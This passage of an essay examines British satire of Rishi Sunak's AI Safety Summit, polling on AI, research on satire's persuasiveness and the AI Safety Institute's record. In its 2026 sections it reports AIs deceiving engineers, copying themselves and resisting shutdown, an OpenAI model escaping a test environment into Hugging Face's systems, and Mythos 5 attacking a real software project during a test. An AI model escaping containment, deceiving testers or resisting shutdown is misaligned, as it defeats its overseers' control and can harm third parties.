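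It is easier to test whether talk of extinction makes ordinary people care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. One group saw five headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic risk, a second saw five about harms such as bias and misinformation, a third saw five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter.

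Reading the catastrophic headlines raised participants' belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms, which they rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the first experiment, it made them slightly more inclined to think AI could cause immediate harms.

In the second experiment, however, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This was probably chance, since it fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. But only the second experiment included British participants (1,500, alongside 1,500 Americans), so the evidence on British readers is more limited than the total of 10,800 participants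 suggests.

The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed capacity for worry. They are much weaker evidence about governments and newspapers, which have limited time, staff and front pages. A minister can sincerely care about both biased software and extinction and still assign all her officials to one of them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction, treating the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulation as open questions. Answering them would require comparing what officials and editors worked on before and after the summit. Five headlines are also much less exposure than months of coverage, and none of them was a satirical column.

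### The charge that Sunak wanted a job

Moore built the whole plot of his dialogue around Sunak's supposed job hunt. The New European columnist rejected that theory because looking too keen puts employers off, Musk was too erratic to return a favor, and other technology bosses would not want a Musk fan. The columnist thought Sunak did the interview "because he desperately wanted to do it".

Sunak lost office in July 2024. In October 2025 he took paid, part-time posts as a senior adviser to Microsoft and to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which then vetted jobs for former ministers, set out the terms in its *Advice Letter* (2025) on Anthropic and its *Advice Letter* (2025) on Microsoft. Sunak said he would give his pay from both to the Richmond Project, a charity he had founded with his wife. He said he would advise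 on economic and geopolitical trends and do some speaking at Microsoft events, but would not lobby or have contact with the British government.

The committee told him never to use privileged information from his time in office. For two years after leaving government, he was also not to:

- lobby the British government for either company or use his contacts to help it
- advise on bids for British government contracts
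- advise on policies where his role as prime minister could create a conflict of interest
- initiate any contact with the government on the companies' behalf

Those two years ended in July 2026.

The committee did not think anyone could reasonably see the Anthropic post as a reward for what he did in office. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made about Anthropic specifically. He reported no one-to-one meetings with the company and said it had approached him after he stood down as leader of the opposition. The committee also found no decision made in expectation of the Microsoft job. It noted that he had announced a £2.5 billion Microsoft investment in November 2023, but that his government had also passed a competition law that could hurt the company. In both letters it acknowledged that some of his policies might have indirectly benefited his future employers.

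The satirists therefore made a good prediction, though they had the wrong employer in mind. But the posts Sunak later took are weak evidence of his motives in 2023. He would have been an obvious person for an AI company to hire two years later whether he called the summit because he wanted a job or only because he feared AI and loved technology. His giving away the pay rules out only a crude financial motive, since people also want status and interesting company from jobs. The committee relied on official records and his own account, neither of which would reveal a private hope.

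The appointments support Hyde's claim about power more than the joke about an audition. Sunak's former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, had already joined Anthropic in May 2025, according to ACOBA's notice *Liam Booth-Smith* (2025). Matt Clifford, whom Sunak had brought in to shape Britain's approach to AI, later became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's sovereign AI* complained that British start-ups would now compete with a lobbyist who had every important official's phone number. All of this could have happened without anyone planning it in 2023. When governments and AI companies need the same few experts and the companies have far more money, people will tend to move from government to the companies.

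### British comment in 2026

In *It's finally happened*, published in the Guardian on 8 April 2026, Emma Brockes announced that she was now worried about AI. She had barely thought about its larger dangers until she read a long New Yorker investigation of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Brockes explained how an AI might deceive its engineers, copy itself to secret servers and resist being turned off, dangers that she said people had previously dismissed as science fiction. She also called Altman a "corporate grifter" whom one would hesitate to put in charge of a stationery shop.

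Brockes's distrust of Altman made her more afraid of AI, whereas Malik's and Rudra's distrust of the companies made them less afraid. Malik and Rudra suspected the industry of exaggerating the danger for profit. Brockes accused Altman of the opposite. She said he had written about human extinction in 2015, but stopped and began promising utopia once OpenAI had become mainly a business. Companies may have done both at different times, but because a commercial motive can explain either behavior, it doesn't show how dangerous AI is.

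The magazine that published Rudra had also shifted toward warning about AI's dangers. In April 2026, a New Statesman (2026) writer warned that AI systems were fast passing the point where humans could understand or control them. The writer cited an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning computer scientist, of a 10–20 percent chance of human extinction within a few decades.

The same magazine also published Séamas O'Reilly, who says he abhors AI hype with a fanatical vehemence. In *AI will not save us*, published in February, O'Reilly (2026) listed scams, sexual abuse material, stolen art and automated missile targeting among the harms AI was already doing. He argued that the industry was a bubble because it had spent $700 billion on a technology that earned less than $60 billion a year. He also mocked Sunak for giving a speech in New Delhi called "AI Will Improve Your Life" while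 employed by Anthropic, so the joke about Sunak's job continued after he left office. O'Reilly's financial argument is serious, but his prediction that AI will probably never be smart enough to replace human labor is much weaker, because a bubble can burst while the technology keeps improving, as happened with the internet.

The science writer Philip Ball restated the distraction argument in September, after Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said that AI companies were gambling with everyone's lives. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, published in the New World (formerly the New European), Ball (2026) departed from the older argument by rejecting the idea that the warnings were purely marketing. He believed that Coxon and Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic colleague who put the risk of extinction within a decade above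 10 percent, were sincere, but he objected that journalists never asked how Hubinger had reached his number. He repeated the objection in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an article for the monthly magazine Prospect in which he blamed the industry for setting the terms of the debate. Others still saw a commercial motive. George Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, wrote that someone from the industry predicts doom whenever AI drops out of the news, because the attention brings in investment.

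Ball's best example was an OpenAI model that got out of a sealed test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Reporters said it had "gone rogue". Ball replied that the engineers had turned off safeguards and accidentally left it a route to the internet, so OpenAI was responsible. He is right about that, but he also wrote that the model was never out of control, because its operators could have switched it off "had they been paying attention". They weren't, and people who fear losing control of AI worry about that kind of company. Ball and Brockes both distrust the companies, as Hyde did in 2023, but they disagree about whether the companies' carelessness could kill everyone.

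## Public opinion, and replies from people worried about AI

No study seems to have measured whether Hyde's column, or other jokes about the summit, changed what people thought of Sunak's AI policy. Polls from before and after give a rough idea of how much goodwill he could have lost, and experiments with other satire suggest which opinions a column like hers might affect.

### Polls before and after the summit

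At least three pollsters asked about AI in the seven weeks before the Musk interview. Ipsos, in *Public attitudes to AI* (2023), used a panel recruited from randomly drawn addresses, which makes its sample unusually good. YouGov (2023) asked people about their confidence in the government and discussed the answers in *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*. PoliticsHome reported Savanta's poll in *Public Supports AI Safety Summit But Thinks Big Tech Has Too Much Influence*. The table gives shortened versions of their questions.

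| Pollster and date | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 14–20 September 2023 | 5,098 UK adults aged 16 and over | Is the UK government doing too much, too little or the right amount to regulate AI? | Too little 60%, right amount 13%, too much 3% |
| Ipsos, same survey | Same | How likely is it that AI will lead to the extinction of the human race? | Likely 19%, unlikely 54% |
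| YouGov, 26 October 2023 | 2,805 adults in Great Britain | How much confidence do you have in current and future UK governments to regulate AI effectively? | Confident 14% |
| Savanta for PoliticsHome, summit week | 2,060 people in the UK | Do you trust the government to develop policies that reduce AI's risks? | Yes 38%, no 51% |
| Savanta for PoliticsHome, same survey | Same | Is it important that the UK hosts the summit? | Important 76%, not important 15% |

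The public liked Sunak's policy more than it trusted his government to carry it out. Savanta also found that 55 percent of people thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy, a milder form of the view behind Hyde's joke about butlers and overlords.

Little of this distrust was about Sunak personally. YouGov's question covered future governments as well as his, and Conservative voters (17 percent) were barely more confident than Labour voters (13 percent). People's answers had also hardly changed since May, although Britain had announced the summit in the meantime. One column probably didn't change opinion much when six months of news about AI hadn't.

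When YouGov asked people what came to mind on the topic of AI, 50 percent chose the effects on everyday life, such as jobs, and 18 percent chose the risk to humanity's survival. But in another YouGov survey from 2023, 64 percent said the government should have realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, 20 points more than a year earlier.

Surveys since the summit show that the public is still uneasy. The government has tracked attitudes to data and AI since 2021, and in the 2023 wave 95 percent of people had heard of AI, according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *The tide is changing* (2023). The 2024 wave had over 5,000 respondents, and its conclusion was that public perceptions "are dominated by concerns", according to Trendall's *DSIT survey on public's attitudes to AI reveals 'fears and concerns'* (2024). Most people still thought regulation was moving too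 slowly, according to Ipsos' *Public Trust in AI* (2024).

After Keir Starmer announced an AI plan in January 2025, the Tony Blair Institute published *What the UK thinks about AI*, which reported a later poll conducted with Ipsos. It found that 39 percent saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20 percent as an opportunity, compared with 32 and 23 percent in Ipsos's September 2023 figures. People may have become slightly more pessimistic about AI's economic effects, but small differences in wording could produce a gap of that size.

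The figures on awareness concern AI in general and don't show how many people had heard of Sunak's policy. Gill called the summit a brief success, but "not one that is likely to be much noticed by the electorate". He thought the coverage had gone well for Sunak, with prime-time news concentrating on driverless cars and possible cures for cancer rather than on machines making people obsolete. He offered no polling for his prediction, but it fits a public that supported the summit without knowing much about AI. Only a quarter of Ipsos's respondents said they knew at least a fair amount about it.

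None of these surveys included the same question about Sunak and AI both just before and just after 2 November. Even that comparison couldn't isolate Hyde's effect, because the Conservatives had trailed Labour in the polls for nearly two years, several other columnists made similar jokes within days, and viewers could find the interview embarrassing without reading a column. A writer for The New European thought Sunak had been having "a pretty good few days" until the interview itself damaged his reputation. To measure Hyde's effect, a researcher would have to show her column to a randomly chosen half of a group and then question everyone.

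### What experiments find about satire

Researchers have run that kind of experiment on other satire, most of it American and much of it from television. The effects are weaker than satirists or their targets might expect. One reason is message discounting, which means dismissing a message as just a joke that isn't worth serious thought. In theory this could help a satirist, because people don't bother to argue with a claim they don't take seriously, but it could also mean that they laugh and forget it.

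The broadest evidence comes from *How satirical news impacts affective responses, learning, and persuasion* (Burgers and Brugman, 2022), a meta-analysis that statistically combined earlier studies with 22,969 participants in total. Satirical news made people feel better than regular news did, but they discounted it more. They learned more from it than from messages with no relevant information, but no more than from regular news. The evidence that satire persuaded people on average was limited.

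The experiments behind that average found effects that were large, small or absent, and occasionally in opposite directions. Satire was more persuasive when it attacked people or organizations, which would help Hyde's column, but less persuasive in print and online than on television, which would limit the column's effect.

Researchers now plan for small effects. For two later experiments in *More engagement equals more persuasion?*, Brugman, Burgers and Beukeboom (2025) chose a sample large enough to detect an effect explaining less than 2 percent of the variation in people's answers.

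In *The underlying mechanisms of the persuasiveness of different types of satirical news*, Droog and Burgers (2024) investigated why the average is so small. In six experiments with 3,139 participants, they presented short invented news transcripts that made the same criticism with or without a joke. One joke compared student debt to herpes, because almost everybody has it and it stays with you for life. The funny versions increased agreement by amusing people and making them less angry, but reduced it by making people discount the message and worry less. These effects roughly cancelled out.

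The finding about worry is awkward for Hyde, because jokes that leave readers less worried undermine her complaint about the giggle. But Droog and Burgers tested jokes about debt, climate change and Brexit, so we can only guess whether hers affect readers the same way.

Brugman and colleagues tested written satire, which is closer to a newspaper column. They adapted an article from the American satirical publication The Onion that mocked McDonald's for advertising healthier food. Participants in the United States and the Netherlands who read it distrusted the company more than those who read a straight report of the same campaign, but no more than those who instead read about Adidas. The satire may therefore only have stopped McDonald's from gaining trust from news of its campaign. Similarly, someone who read Hyde and skipped the reports from Bletchley might have trusted Sunak about as much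 as someone who read neither.

Other experiments found more harm to the target. Kellogg Insight's *Does satire soften the blow of criticism* describes one in which participants saw a picture of the football manager José Mourinho by itself, with a headline criticizing his trouble keeping a job, or with a headline mocking it. The mocking headline damaged his reputation most, and the same happened with an invented person. *The surprising power of satire* reports that the researchers also examined more than 100,000 YouTube comments and found more dehumanizing language under satirical videos than under directly critical ones. The MetaFilter tirade about Sunak's stupidity looks like an example, though the commenter may have disliked him already.

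If Hyde's column had an effect, it was more likely to lower people's opinion of Sunak than to change their minds about AI. It's hard to tell from this research which of her jokes would have done that. In *The Effects of Humor in the Media*, Miczo and Zhao (2026) reviewed 47 articles and found that most compared something funny with something unfunny, without varying what made it funny. A paid participant who reads one transcript is also quite unlike a Guardian reader who has chosen to read Hyde every week for years.

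### Who answered the mockery

Gill's footnote is the only known response to Hyde's column from anyone who works on policy, and he cited it without arguing with it. No AI safety researcher or campaigner is known to have replied to her by name. Such a reply may exist on social media or in a newsletter, but she was mocking the prime minister, so people worried about AI had no obvious reason to feel attacked.

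Ciaran Martin, who had run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and attended the first day of the summit, came closest to answering the satirists as a group. In *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, published by the Blavatnik School of Government, he conceded that the Musk interview was a "silly decision" that would give satirists material for years, but he still thought the summit was a very good idea and well executed. He blamed some of the scorn on a general contempt for the British state. He asked readers to imagine the fanfare if Blair had hosted such an event in 1998, to show how much kinder the public mood had once been. Hyde also mentioned Blair, but as an example of how a prime minister can be too easily impressed.

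Martin argued mainly from the history of the internet. He said its designers didn't plan for deliberate abuse, governments held no early meeting about the danger, and everyone has since suffered cyber-attacks and other harm as a result. He also pointed out that Britain hadn't outbid another country with a better plan, and he thought that without Bletchley there would have been no such meeting about AI.

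In *Rishi Sunak is too late*, published in the Spectator during the week of the summit and before the interview, Sean Thomas called the meeting "a sincere and valuable attempt" at global governance but thought, in the words of his headline, that "the AI monster is at the door". He wanted Sunak to know about Jimmy Apples, an anonymous account on X that had correctly predicted the release date of OpenAI's GPT-4. Despite his alarm, Thomas also made fun of Sunak, picturing him herding Conservative MPs toward the edge of a cliff at the next election.

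### A foolish host and a real danger

Both men support the simplest reply to the satire, which is that the danger can be real even if the host is foolish. This is correct, because whether a future AI system escapes human control will not depend on how Sunak behaved in front of Musk.

A satirist can answer that a speaker's credibility still matters when the audience can't check the claim. Most people know little about AI, and Sunak had relied partly on the developers' own warnings. If he was too impressed by technology companies to judge what they told him, people should give his warnings less weight. That is a fair reason to look for more reliable sources, and some were available, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Hyde could add that she never said the danger wasn't real.

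Martin saw much less danger in AI than Thomas did. He thought the existential threat was "probably remote" and recalled that governments had once prepared for a "Cyber 9/11" that never came, while neglecting the ordinary software flaws that criminals were exploiting every day. His defense of the summit therefore depends only on AI creating serious problems that governments should discuss early, even if extinction is unlikely.

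### The institute's record

Defenders of the summit can also point to the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which became a working organization. By February 2024 it had hired 23 new researchers and begun testing models before release. Late that year, it and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. After it was renamed in 2025, the institute kept working on loss of control, including whether models hide their abilities from testers. By February 2026, it and outside partners were running a £27 million program to fund research on making AI do what people intend.

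Gill had suspected that British influence on AI might already have peaked. The institute has since made agreements with the United States, France, Canada, Germany and Australia, so he was at least too gloomy about cooperation on testing. However, he was writing about who would set the rules, which is a separate question from testing.

In October 2026, the institute reported on why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had attacked a real software project during a test, and drew lessons about model behavior and oversight. When the institute first disclosed the misconduct, in *Incident Report* (2026), it said it had found no resulting harm but admitted it had no monitoring designed to catch such behavior while the test was running. The misconduct was evidence of the kind of deception that ministers had set up the institute to look for, but it fell far short of showing that AI will kill everyone.

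A satirist would mock a safety institute that lets a model misbehave on the public internet and notices afterward. She could also make the more serious criticism that the institute inspects companies' models but doesn't decide which ones are released. The institute described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary in September 2025, and it has since announced a partnership with Microsoft and a closer one with Google DeepMind. Critics more concerned with present harms could add that bias was among the institute's first subjects in 2023, yet no title on its blog mentions it.

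The institute's record is a better defence of Sunak's policy than of his on-stage interview with Musk. He had announced the institute a week before the interview, and nothing suggests that it needed the publicity. Someone could accept everything the institute has achieved and still agree with Hyde about the giggling. But its record weakens her joke about butlers, because the institute has found and published faults in the companies' products.

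### The cost to politicians

The last reply is that mockery may deter politicians from talking about AI safety because they don't want to be laughed at. Martin's complaint about a "torrent of cynicism" comes close to this argument. The polls are only weak evidence against it, because the majority support they found for the summit and for more regulation was probably shallow. Only 18 percent of Savanta's respondents wanted the government to focus more on AI's risks than its opportunities, while 46 percent wanted equal attention to both. A minister might gain few votes by discussing extinction and still fear ridicule in the press.

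Later events are consistent with this reply but don't prove it. Starmer's government emphasized the opportunities of AI in 2025, although the Tony Blair Institute found that the public was more inclined to see risks. Ministers may have learned from the ridicule to avoid the subject, but their desire for economic growth was reason enough to talk about opportunities. The government also kept Sunak's institute, which it could have closed if the association with him was so embarrassing.

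Satirists can say that they are mocking behavior politicians could easily avoid. Kamala Harris spoke about AI's dangers that week without interviewing Musk, and Martin thought she balanced distant and present risks "a little more deftly" than Sunak did. If columnists spared every politician with an important cause, ministers could use good causes as cover for bad judgment. This defense works well for Hyde's jokes about fandom and butlers, which mock deference to rich men. It works less well for the line about Skynet, because the next minister who warns about losing control of AI will remind people of the same film, even if she doesn't admire Musk.
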